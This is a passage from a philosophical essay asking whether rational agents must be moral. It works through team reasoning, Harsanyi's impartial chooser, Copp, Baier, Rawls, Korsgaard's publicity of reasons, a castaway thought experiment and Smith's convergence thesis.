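If she isn't sure that her neighbour is a team reasoner, then in Bacharach's theory she does whatever best serves the team, taking into account that some members may not be thinking as members. Let *ω* be the chance that her neighbour thinks as a member, and assume that he defects otherwise. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected total is 6*ω* + 5(1 − *ω*), or 5 + *ω*. If they defect, it is 2. So she should cooperate even if *ω* is zero, which means letting a known defector exploit her.

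The answer can change if exploitation does more damage. Suppose a lone defector gets 4 and his victim gets −3, for a total of 1. Cooperating then gives an expected total of 1 + 5*ω*, which is more than 2 only if *ω* is above 0.2. Gold and Colman write that players who cared equally about both payoffs would turn the standard dilemma into Hi-Lo. This is roughly right for the harsher game, where even an impartial player does better to defect against a defector, so impartial players still need some way to settle on cooperating together. It isn't right for the standard payoffs, because impartial players would then cooperate whatever the other did.

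Sugden doesn't think team reasoning should require anyone to be a victim. In his theory, people reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, and the plan must leave everyone better off than they could guarantee on their own. These conditions are closer to reasonableness than to collective rationality. Gold and Colman point out that they also have an odd consequence for Hi-Lo. In Sugden's later work, a convention must benefit everyone but need not be the best available, so two boats that always meet at the south reef would qualify.

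### Why think as a member?

Team reasoning gives the newcomer a way to decide how to act once she thinks of herself and her neighbour as "we". Bacharach thought that this way of seeing the situation is a matter of psychology and that she doesn't choose it. Sugden thinks she can choose it but can't assess the choice as a means to her ends, because whether an act is a good means depends on whether it is supposed to serve her ends or the team's, and that is what she is choosing.

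The philosopher Susan Hurley was more hopeful. She pointed out that an individual can see that her group could achieve results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. This seems a good reason to think as a team in Hi-Lo, and it doesn't rely on any moral premise, because the newcomer wants the larger catch for herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is a good reason to want the team to exist, but she would do better still if her neighbour thought as a member and she only pretended to. Hurley's argument therefore fails when an agent can gain by free riding, unless others can detect pretence, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers can.

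Gauthier later moved towards team reasoning. In a 2013 reworking of his theory, he suggested that rational people who interact must look for outcomes in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Gold and Colman report that he recognised that he had no argument that instrumental rationality requires this, and they doubt that there is one.

Another argument appeals to the similarity between the players. If there is only one rational answer and both players are equally rational, both will reach it, so the real choice is between 3 each and 1 each. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Istrate (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, notes that superrationality, team reasoning and the economist John Roemer's "Kantian optimisation" lead to the same choice in simple symmetric games, but for different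 reasons. Roemer's agents choose whatever would be best if everyone did it. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this magical thinking, because the agents act as if their own choice could control other people's.

Superrationality adds no moral premise, so it would strengthen the argument if it worked. Suppose the newcomer takes her own choice as evidence of her neighbour's and thinks there is a chance *m* that they will choose alike. Cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*m*, so she should cooperate if *m* is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. Most decision theorists reject this reasoning because her choice doesn't cause his. Even those who accept it would need to ask how similar the two are. If he keeps the limit out of lifelong habit and she is still calculating, her decision to take thirty is hardly evidence that he will.

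A more ambitious reply is to ask why the individual's point of view should come first. When the newcomer dries fish for the winter, she gives something up today for the sake of the person she will be in January. Gold and Colman explain that theorists can model one person as a series of momentary selves, who sometimes fail to cooperate with each other much as neighbours do. Only today's self can make today's choice. If it followed that only today's self's ends count, the newcomer would have no reason to provide for January unless she cared about January now. Most people think her life as a whole gives her a reason even if she doesn't. So the fact that individuals make the choices can't show that only individual ends count.

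This seems to be the best reply that doesn't start from a moral premise. It makes self-interest harder to treat as the obvious default, and it may show that thinking as a group member is no less rational than thinking as an individual. But the argument works only if an agent who doesn't think as a member is irrational. Saying that she must think as a member because her neighbours' hunger matters as much as her own is already a moral claim.

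### Harsanyi's impartial chooser

The economist John Harsanyi claimed that ethics is part of the theory of rational behaviour. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), he divides that theory into three branches. Decision theory covers an individual pursuing her own goals, game theory covers several individuals each pursuing their own, and ethics covers rational behaviour that serves society's common interests.

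His method is to ask what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of occupying each position in society. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. His preference would be a moral one if he would still favour capitalism without knowing whether he would be a millionaire or a labourer. If there are *n* people with utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, each position has a chance of 1/*n*, so the expected utility of a social arrangement is

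*W* = (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*.

Harsanyi concludes that a rational person who judges impartially will want to maximise average utility.

Suppose the ten islanders must choose between two ways of sharing the lagoon. Under the first, everyone gets 20 units of utility. Under the second, eight people get 25 and two get 5, for an average of 21. Harsanyi's impartial chooser would pick the second because its average is higher. John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their place in society, but he thought they should judge an arrangement by how well its worst-off members do, which favours the first. Harsanyi called this a technical mistake about how to choose rationally. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men were modelling different moral ideals. Rawls cared about autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi wanted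 a wholly impersonal standpoint. If Moehler is right, rationality can't settle how to share the lagoon until someone has decided which ideal the choice should express.

Harsanyi also offers a proof that doesn't rely on an imaginary choice. He assumes that individuals' personal preferences are consistent in the way decision theory requires, and that a person's moral preferences are too. His third assumption is that if someone prefers one option and nobody prefers the other, the first is morally better. It follows that the person must morally rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If the ranking also treats everyone equally, the weights must be the same. But Harsanyi himself describes the third assumption as a moral postulate, and the requirement of equal treatment is plainly another.

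Harsanyi's proof concerns what a person's moral preferences must be like, and he does not claim that she will act on them. Her personal preferences guide her everyday behaviour. Her moral preferences guide her thinking in "possibly very rare" moments when she forces herself to be impartial, and they may have little influence on what she does. He allows that the millionaire's selfish preference may be very reasonable from his own point of view. The newcomer could therefore correctly work out the best arrangement for the island and still take thirty fish without being irrational under Harsanyi's theory.

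Even if she took the impartial standpoint, she might still exceed the limit. If ten extra fish would please her more than their loss would harm the others, taking them would raise average utility. Harsanyi avoids this result by applying his test to rules instead of single acts. The right rule is the one that would produce the most utility if everybody followed it in situations of that kind, and the right rule on the island is presumably not to exceed the limit.

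Harsanyi also took from Kant the idea that if the newcomer believes other people should repay what they borrow from her, she has to admit that she should repay what she borrows from them. This is a good argument against someone who makes moral demands on others and exempts herself, but a careful amoralist makes no such demands. She wants her neighbours to repay her, and she may threaten them if they don't, but she needn't believe that they ought to.

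Sen and Williams argue that it begs a large question to assume that rationality requires a person to make all her decisions by a single criterion. It begs a further question to assume that a society has, or should have, one decision-maker choosing for everyone. They also complain that utilitarians treat people as places where utility is found, so that individuals matter no more than separate petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. The newcomer may have duties to the woman who taught her to mend nets, and she will miss them if she looks only at the island's total. If so, judging as though the group were one agent requires more than rationality does and can also leave out part of morality.

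### What a society would be rational to choose

David Copp avoids averaging by asking what the society itself needs. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), he argued that a moral code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it as its shared code. A society chooses rationally, in his sense, if its choice serves its needs and non-moral values. The society need not actually make this choice. As Copp explains in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, a code that permits birth control could be justified for a society whose members firmly believe birth control is wrong.

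Copp's theory improves on identifying morality with whatever rules a society has. Suppose the islanders' limit is twenty, but a biologist could show that the lagoon will collapse unless they reduce it to fifteen. On Copp's theory, taking twenty might then be wrong even though everyone allows it. The theory also gives the newcomer a way to reach moral beliefs through ordinary inquiry, since facts about what the island needs help to determine what is wrong there. So if Copp's theory is right, social life and good reasoning could lead her from believing that the islanders forbid something to believing that it is wrong.

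They wouldn't necessarily take her any further. Copp, in *Morality in a Natural World*, denies that moral beliefs always motivate people. One of his examples is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but may feel no motivation to do so. The newcomer could likewise believe that taking thirty fish is wrong and feel no motivation to take fewer.

A policy can also be rational for a society to choose without being rational for each member to follow. If the islanders voted on whether to have a limit, the newcomer should vote for it, because she is better off if everyone keeps it than if nobody does. Once it is in force, she gains by breaking it undetected. Her vote and her cheating serve the same ends, so they are consistent. She would be inconsistent if she had promised to keep the limit and thought she ought to keep promises, but a society's hypothetical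 choice isn't a promise by anyone. Gold and Colman quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

Copp doesn't claim to have closed this gap. He later removed rational choice from the theory, partly because a standard of rational choice would itself need justifying. In the revised version, a code is justified if having it would serve the society's needs and values better than having any other. He treats the question of whether it is rational to be moral as a question about how two kinds of norm are related. In his view, morality's authority doesn't depend on the answer, just as rationality's authority doesn't depend on whether moral people are always rational. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it can't also use the theory to defend premise 4.

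### Reasons with social roots

Kurt Baier tried to close the gap by arguing that reasons are partly social. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), he argued that the purpose of morality is to provide reasons that override self-interest when everyone would suffer if everyone followed self-interest. In *The Rational and the Moral Order* (1995), he describes practical reasoning as a social enterprise. Children learn what counts as a reason for what from adults, who correct them and pass on guidelines that earlier generations have improved. Baier distinguishes self-anchored reasons, which come from an agent's own concerns, from society-anchored reasons, which come from guidelines that everyone has reason to want people in general to follow.

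On this view, the newcomer is wrong to think of self-interest as the part of her reasoning that she didn't get from society. She learned from other people to weigh her needs next winter against what she wants tonight, just as she learned about the catch limit. Since she has good reason to want the islanders to put the limit before their appetites, Baier thinks society-anchored reasons can properly outweigh her own.

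However, someone can learn arithmetic from others and then use it to cheat them, so the social origin of a person's standards doesn't show that they must favour society. The second part of Baier's argument is more promising, but it has the same difficulty as the vote. The agent has reason to want people in general to put the limit first, and to be subject to it herself if she can't have it otherwise. This doesn't include wanting to obey it in the fog. Baier could answer that the agent has no claim to an exemption she wouldn't grant to anyone else. Most people would agree, but this amounts to saying that it is unfair of her to make an exception of herself, and the argument was supposed to derive fairness rather than assume it.

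### The rational and the reasonable

W. M. Sibley's *The Rational Versus the Reasonable* (1953) distinguishes being rational from being reasonable. If we know only that someone is rational, we know that she will pursue her ends intelligently, but not what those ends are. If we know that she is reasonable in her dealings with others, we also know that she is willing to act on a principle that they and she can reason from in common, and that she considers how her actions affect them. An egoist can therefore be rational but not reasonable in this sense.

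Suppose only one person on the island can repair boats, and he demands half of everybody's catch in return. The islanders will starve if they refuse, so they will agree. His demand may be rational, since he has judged his bargaining position correctly, but it is unreasonable.

Rawls adopted this distinction, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that the reasonable and the rational are complementary ideas but that neither can be derived from the other. People who were only rational would lack a sense of justice and wouldn't see that other people's claims carry weight of their own, while people who were only reasonable would have no ends to pursue through fair cooperation. Rawls cited Gauthier as someone who had tried to derive the reasonable from the rational. He also withdrew his earlier statement that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. The people in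 his thought experiment choose rationally, but under conditions, such as ignorance of their own position, that he included because they are fair.

Rawls thought that attempts at the derivation either fail or rely on some reasonable condition. He didn't prove that it is impossible, but the arguments in this section support him. Harsanyi's chooser ignores her own position because impartiality requires it, and Baier's newcomer needs to object to making an exception of herself.

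The same premise appears in recent work on artificial agents. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should estimate what agreements the people affected by a decision would reach, and use shortcuts when a full estimate would take too many resources. They treat such agreement as the ideal for designers to aim at and don't try to show that every rational system would adopt it. That is sensible for designers, who can try to build reasonableness into a system, but a defender of premise 4 has to explain how a newcomer who lacks reasonableness would get it by reasoning.

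### Which group?

Even if rationality required her to think as a member of a group, she would still need to know which group. The choice of group matters a lot in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, where every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each of the four players. The table shows what a contributor should do if she cares only about the total payoff of the group she identifies with.

| She identifies with | Return to that group from 1 unit | She should |
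|---|---|---|
| Herself alone | 0.4 | Keep it |
| Herself and one other | 0.8 | Keep it |
| Herself and two others | 1.2 | Contribute |
| All four players | 1.6 | Contribute |

Two players who reason perfectly as a pair will therefore free ride on the other two. On the island, the newcomer might identify with her crew, her family or the other recent settlers, and a loyal crew might agree to take thirty fish each and keep quiet about it. Each crew member would be doing her part in the plan that is best for "us". Identifying with the whole island would prevent this, but it might also lead the newcomer to support raids on the next island.

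Bacharach predicted that people will tend to identify with a group when one outcome is clearly best for everyone in it. This is a psychological hypothesis, so it doesn't settle which group she ought to identify with. The choice of group also matters in Copp's theory, because he holds that an act is wrong relative to a particular society and might not be wrong relative to another. The principle that she should identify with everyone her action affects belongs to morality, because it is about whose interests count. It is an attractive principle, and it would protect the other islanders and the people on the next island.

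Some philosophers would say that a fully rational person must accept such a principle, because rationality applies to ends as well as means. Gold and Colman call this a "thick" conception of rationality and give Christine Korsgaard's Kantian theory as an example. If such a theory is right, the newcomer's selfishness is a failure of reason. But a theory of what any rational agent must value would presumably apply to a hermit too, so it would be hard to see why she had to come to the island to learn that her selfishness was irrational.

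## Could an agent have a morality of its own, apart from any society?

A defender of the sociality condition would say that a hermit has no use for a morality, because there is nobody for her to be selfish towards. In the 2013 forum threads, the participant who defined morality as a way for communities to act on their members' preferences went further and called a "subjective" morality, one that depends on a single person's preferences, incoherent. They argued that morality regulates conduct in groups, just as language exists for communication, so a morality of one's own is as paradoxical as a language that only one person understands.

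If moralities are like languages, someone who lives alone can have a morality, as long as others could understand and follow it. Suppose the newcomer keeps a diary in a code she invented as a child. Nobody else can read it, but the code has rules, she sometimes makes mistakes in it, and she could teach it to a neighbour in a week. The last speaker of a dying language is in much the same position. Neither case is paradoxical, whereas a language that nobody else could ever learn would be much stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defining morality similarly treats a code as a person's own morality only if she would be willing for others to follow it, and she could be willing without having any neighbours.

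The defender also held that a preference for one flavour of ice cream isn't a moral preference, because it affects nobody else. An opponent pointed to someone who isn't religious but thinks incest between consenting, infertile adults is wrong even if nobody finds out. This person seems to have a moral view, even though there is no conflict for morality to settle. The defender answered that people with such views campaign to ban what they dislike. That explains why a society has to deal with these views, but a person who disapproves privately seems to hold the same view as one who campaigns.

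In another thread, one participant claimed that only actions that affect others are morally relevant, so nobody can work out what is right from one person's values alone. A second participant imagined a machine that takes in an agent's values and the state of the world and reports what the agent should do. It gives different agents different answers, but it always does the same calculation, so the answers are objective in the way that people's heights are. The first participant objected that the machine didn't need anyone else's preferences. The second replied that other people's preferences are part of the state of the world, so the machine takes them into account in the same way it takes rocks into account.

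The opponent is right that an answer can be objective and still depend on the agent's values. But the newcomer could take her neighbours into account the same way she takes the reef into account when she steers home, as things that might damage her boat. The critic would say that the machine then reports what she should do but not what she morally should do, and at that point the two sides disagree only about the word "moral".

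### Is morality social by definition?

Philosophers argued about the word "morality" in the 1960s. William Frankena compared two kinds of definition in *Recent Conceptions of Morality* (1963) and *The Concept of Morality* (1966). On a formal definition, a person's morality is whatever principles she treats as supreme and is prepared to apply to everyone. On a social definition, her principles must also judge actions by how they affect other people or other sentient beings. Frankena favoured the social definition.

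The argument for his view is that the formal definition is too broad. A man might live for beauty, be willing to let a neighbour drown to save a painting, and think everyone should do the same. Under the formal definition he has an unusual morality, but it seems more natural to say that he has replaced morality with something else.

Frankena's requirement, though, is about what a morality covers, not how many people hold it. A dissenter can meet it with principles nobody else shares if those principles take other people into account. So an individual can have a morality of her own even if morality is social by definition in Frankena's sense.

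W. D. Falk took the other side in *Morality, Self, and Others* (1963), which appeared in *Morality and the Language of Conduct*, the same collection as Frankena's first essay. Falk thought that an "ought" that concerns only the agent can bind her as firmly as one that concerns others. A woman who decides that she ought to stop drinking may have to struggle against strong inclinations and may find on reflection that her reasons are conclusive. Her resolution looks as moral as a promise to a friend if morality matters because people commit themselves to it after reflection. If an "ought" is instead moral only because it serves society, she can always ask whether she really ought to do what is moral.

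This makes it difficult to support premise 4 with a definition. The argument from social rationality requires both that morality concern other people and that a person find conclusive reason to be moral. Defining "moral" as "what a person finds conclusive reason to do" doesn't guarantee the first, and defining it as "concerned with other people" doesn't guarantee the second.

If Frankena's side is right, the woman who has stopped drinking has a personal ideal instead of a morality, but she has exactly as much reason to stay sober as before. If Falk's side is right, a newcomer who has thought hard and settled on self-interest may count as having a morality, but her neighbours still don't have enough fish. Frankena (1973) later distinguished the two questions at stake in *O definiowaniu sądów, zasad i kodeksów moralnych*, an article in Polish on defining moral judgements, principles and codes.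 One is how to tell moral judgements from other normative judgements, and the other is how to justify them. Someone could answer the first completely and make no progress on the second.

The definition can still affect how people argue. According to the encyclopedia entry, act-consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, applies as well to a desert island as to a city. Critics of act-consequentialism would therefore benefit from a definition on which morality concerns how people treat each other. But a consequentialist who lost that argument could give up the word "moral" and keep asking which act has the best consequences.

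### Korsgaard's argument that reasons are public

Christine Korsgaard makes a bolder argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that doesn't depend on how anyone defines morality. She holds that reasons for action can't be private to one person. If she is right, the newcomer can't treat her neighbours' reasons as reasons for them alone.

Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which they get from a conception of who they are, such as seeing themselves as a parent or a citizen. They need some such conception because they are human, which for Korsgaard means being an animal that can't act without one. She concludes that anyone who acts must value her own humanity.

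Korsgaard concedes that the newcomer can value her own humanity without valuing everyone else's and still be consistent. Consistency requires her to admit that her neighbour's hunger is a reason for him to fish, just as hers is a reason for her, but his hunger needn't be a reason for her to do anything. Their reasons could keep them in conflict forever.

To fill this gap, Korsgaard turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Wittgenstein imagines someone who has a sensation she can't describe to anybody, even as a tickle or an itch, so she calls it "S" whenever it occurs. On Korsgaard's reading, a word has a meaning only if it can be used wrongly. This person can't use "S" wrongly, because she has nothing to check her use against except her own inclination to say it, so "S" has no meaning.

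Korsgaard thinks reasons work similarly. To call hunger a reason to fish is to say that one should fish because of it. A "should" needs somebody to lay it down and somebody who could disobey, so "it takes two to make a reason". But the two can be parts of one person, the self that thinks and the self that acts. Korsgaard also accepts that someone could have a personal language, as long as they could in principle communicate it. So at this stage of the argument, a hermit can still have reasons.

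Korsgaard next considers conversation. It is nearly impossible to hear words in a familiar language as mere noise. If a neighbour calls the newcomer's name, she can walk on, but she will be ignoring him, and she will probably want to give an excuse. Korsgaard infers that he gave her a reason to stop by calling her name.

An egoist could reply that people are just very susceptible to pressure. In answer, Korsgaard borrows from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose the newcomer is tormenting a stranger, who asks how she would like it if someone did that to her. She realises that she would resent it as well as dislike it, and to resent it is to think that her tormentor ought to stop because she objects. She would have this claim on her tormentor simply because she is someone. The stranger is someone too, so he has the same claim on her. Korsgaard thinks the newcomer could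 escape this conclusion only by hearing the stranger's question as noise.

### Understanding a reason without sharing it

Alisabeth Ayars, in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons* (2024), writes that most philosophers who have discussed this argument reject it. The main objection is that people can communicate their reasons without coming to share them. In later work, Korsgaard said that, on the view she opposes, private reasons are like toothbrushes, which are all much alike though everyone must have their own. Michael Garnett, in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), points out that someone with private reasons can still recognise when another person is being irrational. If two boats are racing for one shoal, the newcomer can see that her rival has good reason to cut inside the reef. If he doesn't, she will think he has made a mistake, but she has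 no reason to correct it.

Like Harsanyi's point about repaying debts, the stranger's question works only on someone who makes moral demands of her own. The newcomer may understand the question and admit that she would hate to be in the stranger's place. But if she is a consistent egoist, in that place she would fight her tormentor or run away, without resenting him or thinking that her objection gave him a reason to stop.

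In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Deryck Beyleveld argues that Korsgaard didn't need Wittgenstein. He thinks her argument from language explains at most why one agent must treat another as an agent. He prefers the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must claim a right to what she needs to act at all, such as life, health and freedom. Since she claims this right solely because she is an agent, she must grant it to all agents.

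Williams objected to an argument he had modelled on Gewirth's. He said that an agent who needs her freedom has reason to resist anyone who threatens it, but she can resist without claiming that they ought to leave her alone. Beyleveld agrees that this refutes Williams's version but denies that it refutes Gewirth's. On his reconstruction, an agent who ought to defend what she needs must hold that others ought not to take it. But a chess player ought to defend her queen without thinking that her opponent ought not to capture it. Beyleveld could answer that nobody needs a queen in order to act. That makes freedom far more important for an agent to defend, but it isn't obvious why it should give anyone else a reason not to take it.

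Joshua Gert's *Korsgaard's Private-Reasons Argument* (2002) offers a more constructive criticism. Gert rejects both of Korsgaard's arguments from Wittgenstein, but he thinks reasons are public in one respect. A reason justifies an action if it makes doing it rational, and requires the action if it makes not doing it irrational. Gert holds that reasons apply to everyone only in their justifying role. The neighbour's hunger would then make it rational for the newcomer to give him her supper, but not irrational for her to eat it herself. Premise 4, however, depends on reasons that require action.

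Korsgaard has since emphasised that she meant only an analogy with Wittgenstein. Gert (2015), in *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, argues that even the analogy works against her. Wittgenstein denied that following a rule requires a mental representation of the rule, but Korsgaard thinks human action essentially involves being guided by principles. He also played down the first-person point of view that her theory starts from.

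R. Jay Wallace agrees with Korsgaard's conclusion but not with her argument for it. In *The Publicity of Reasons* (2009), he observes that the more reason someone has to do something, the more reason others have not to interfere. The newcomer has a much stronger reason to keep out of her neighbour's way if he is rowing a sick child to the doctor than if he is fetching his pipe. Wallace thinks the best explanation is that reasons are public. But as Ayars explains, Wallace takes this to be a substantive truth about what people have reason to do, which doesn't follow from the concept of a reason. On his view, an egoist is mistaken but needn't be contradicting herself.

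Wallace's pattern may also have a more social explanation. *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* attributes it to a shared intention to respect each other's projects. The evidence is that people seem to have less reason to keep out of the way of someone who interferes with others whenever he likes, which is puzzling if his reasons bind everyone by their nature. Anyone could in principle drop the shared intention, but the paper answers that social creatures are committed to it because they can't make sense of their lives without cooperation. That is plausible for most people, but the newcomer could cooperate with the islanders in daylight without ever forming the intention.

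Ayars defends Korsgaard's side in a new way, arguing that judging what someone else should do is a kind of decision on that person's behalf. If the newcomer judges that her neighbour should fish the north reef, she has in this sense decided on his behalf to fish there, so blocking his boat would conflict with her own decision. Ayars extends this to judgements about reasons, concluding that anyone who thinks others have reasons must count those reasons against interfering.

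Ayars admits that the egoist doesn't seem confused about what reasons are, and she claims only that her conclusion follows if her theory of judgement is true. Even if it is, the newcomer might avoid the commitment by not judging what her neighbours have reason to do. For most strategic purposes, she only has to predict what they will do, which she can often work out from what they want.

### Alone on an atoll

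Suppose the newcomer's boat had missed the island and drifted to an empty atoll, where she would live until she died, and nobody would ever learn what she did there. The sociality condition implies that she would have no reason to be moral.

A castaway who washes ashore alone with a crate of rum could drink herself into a stupor every day and let all her skills decay. Kant thought that people have a duty to themselves to develop their talents, and he later wrote that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all. Korsgaard's theory gives this idea some support, since it holds that a person's thinking self can bind her acting self with nobody else around.

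A defender of the sociality condition can say that the castaway is being foolish, not immoral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes, Mill and most secular philosophers in the English-speaking tradition would agree, because they limit morality to behaviour that directly or indirectly affects others. The entry suggests that self-regarding duties may be left over from a time when people didn't clearly distinguish morality from obedience to God. Marcus Singer also raised a puzzle about such duties in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). People can usually release others from what they owe them, so if the castaway owes it to herself to stay sober, she can apparently release herself whenever she wants a drink. The defender can therefore deny that she is immoral without giving up much, except that this means rejecting Kant's view that people have duties to themselves.

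Cruelty is harder to dismiss. The castaway finds an injured seabird and considers pulling off its wings for fun. If the "others" in the condition are only people, she has no moral reason not to. Kant didn't think people owe duties directly to animals, but he condemned cruelty to them partly because it dulls the sympathy people need in dealing with each other. That reason doesn't apply to the castaway, who will never deal with anyone again. Kant also classed restraint towards animals as a duty to oneself, but a defender who has just given up such duties can't use that argument.

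The defender could count the bird as one of the "others". But the condition also says that the others' conduct must affect the agent, and a crippled bird can't do anything to her. Dropping that half of the condition would protect the bird, but the defender would have to make a major concession, that the castaway has a moral reason simply because there is a creature she could hurt, whether or not the two of them form anything like a society. Korsgaard accepts something like this. She thinks that an animal's cries, like a person's words, are more than mere noise, and that an animal can obligate someone just as another person can.

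The castaway also arrived with a shipmate, who died on the beach after making her promise never to read a packet of his letters. Years later, the letters are still readable and she is bored. Reading them wouldn't weaken anyone's trust in promises, since she is alone. If promises bind only because they help people cooperate, this one stopped binding when he died. A defender of this view can accept that, but must then say that the many people who would leave the letters unread are being sentimental.

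Alternatively, one could say that she made the promise as a member of a society of two, and that it still holds although that society has ended. This gives the more attractive verdict, but the condition then requires only that she once lived among others. The condition also no longer fits the idea that she needs morality because other people's conduct affects her, since nobody else's conduct affects her now.

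Baier's point about the social origin of reasons doesn't help the defender here, because a reason learned from others can still apply when one is alone. The castaway learned about promises and cruelty from other people, but she also learned to swim from them, and she still has reason to swim if she falls into the water.

The case of the bird is therefore the strongest reason to reject the sociality condition. If the bird's pain gives the castaway a reason to leave it alone, the hunger of the newcomer's neighbours could give her the same kind of reason to leave them their fish. She would then have that reason even in the fog, and even if the islanders had never agreed on a limit.

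## Would rational agents converge on social values, and on no others?

If the neighbours' hunger gives the newcomer a reason to leave them their fish, other agents who reason well should be able to see that reason too. According to the convergence claim, they would also come to share certain values, whatever they wanted at the start. Some defenders add that such agents would come to share only social values.

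Suppose two more strangers settle on the island, and both reason as well as the newcomer. The newcomer wants a comfortable life. One stranger, a botanist, wants to catalogue every seaweed in the lagoon, and the other wants to build the tallest possible tower of shells. After ten years they will probably share many beliefs, such as how many fish the lagoon can spare and what the islanders do to cheats. They may also follow the same rules, because all three are better off where people keep the catch limit and return each other's nets. But the botanist may keep the limit only because starving islanders wouldn't lend him a boat. If he had come to share a final end with the islanders, he would still want them to eat after he finished his catalogue.

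Agents can therefore converge on beliefs, rules or final ends, and convergence on one doesn't guarantee convergence on another. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that rational agents might agree about what each of them has reason to do. All three strangers could agree that the botanist has reason to dive for seaweed and the tower builder has reason to collect shells, while wanting completely different things.

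Michael Smith, whose theory Sobel criticises, meant the stronger claim that fully rational agents would have the same desires, each described from the agent's own point of view. If two islanders each want the only sheltered mooring for themselves, their desires match in this sense. Sobel's simplest example is a world where every rational agent wants only his or her own pleasure. Agents who agree in this way can easily come into conflict. Kant tells of King Francis I of France declaring that he wanted exactly what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. A defender of the argument from social rationality needs agents to converge on ends they can pursue together.

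The shared end also has to be specific enough to guide action. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life or avoid mistakes, but the newcomer couldn't work out from this how many fish to take. Sobel worries that someone determined to find convergence could answer every disagreement by describing people's desires in vaguer terms.

### Smith's first argument

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want if they were fully rational. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes his aim as reconciling the objectivity of moral statements with their power to motivate, given that motivation depends on people's desires. But if fully rational people wanted different things, what was right would differ from person to person, so Smith needed their desires to converge.

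Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why he needed every possible rational agent to converge, including agents very unlike us. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would all agree, but only by accident, and people who had started with other desires would have agreed on something else.

His main evidence was that moral arguments tend to bring people into agreement. He thought the best explanation was that they are discovering the same truths. He added that people overlook how much they already agree, and that argument has helped to end disputes that once seemed as hopeless as today's do.

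Sobel replies that many of these arguments were poor. They often contained factual mistakes, and they often succeeded because the people who might have objected were in no position to do so, or because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to logic. The two sides also usually shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. People who use words like "cruel" and "brave" in the same way already agree about a lot, so an argument between them may only reveal existing agreement. Supporting Smith's claim would require historical cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Smith also thought that religion had held back moral reasoning. If he was right, agreements that rested on religious authority tell us little about what better-informed people would accept.

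As evidence, present-day agreement has similar weaknesses. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that people have practical reasons to conform to the morality around them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may diverge with more of it. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

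The walking comparison depends on the assumption that reflection wanders. If reflection is more like walking downhill into a valley, people who start far apart will end up in the same place. People's agreement today is compatible with both views, so it doesn't show which is right.

### Tastes and ideals

Some rational people prefer wine and others prefer beer, which looks like a counterexample to convergence. Smith answered that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel thinks this answer works for tastes, but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it if he ever comes to like it, whereas he doesn't want to be cruel even if he someday comes to want to.

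Smith's original claim requires rational agents to agree about which of their desires are mere tastes, and also to share their ideals. But some ideals are personal. The botanist may want to be a person who studies seaweed, even when he is sick of it, without thinking that people who ignore seaweed are irrational. It is hard to see why better reasoning would take this ideal away from him or give it to the tower builder. This is a serious objection to convergence on everything, but someone who expects rational agents to converge only on social values can accept it.

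Sobel also objects that, on Smith's account, if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have reason to do anything, even to avoid pain. The botanist would lose his reason to dive once he learned that other rational people don't care about seaweed. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and thinks that a person's optional projects can give her reasons that other people don't have.

Smith now accepts that his defence of convergence failed, though for a different reason. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon (after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon). Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon comes to believe that people should follow principles they could justify to one another. We can't settle which of them reasoned ideally by asking whose premises lead to the moral truth,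 because on Smith's theory the moral truth depends on what ideal reasoners would agree about. In 1994, he tried to discount dissenters as guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he couldn't explain what those faults are without assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude.

### What an ideal agent would want

Smith's new argument starts with the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standards. A parasite gets its food from a host at the host's expense, so we can rank parasites by how well they do this without making any moral assumptions. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts to satisfy its desires, so an ideal agent has these capacities to the fullest and exercises them robustly, meaning that it would still exercise them if circumstances were somewhat different.

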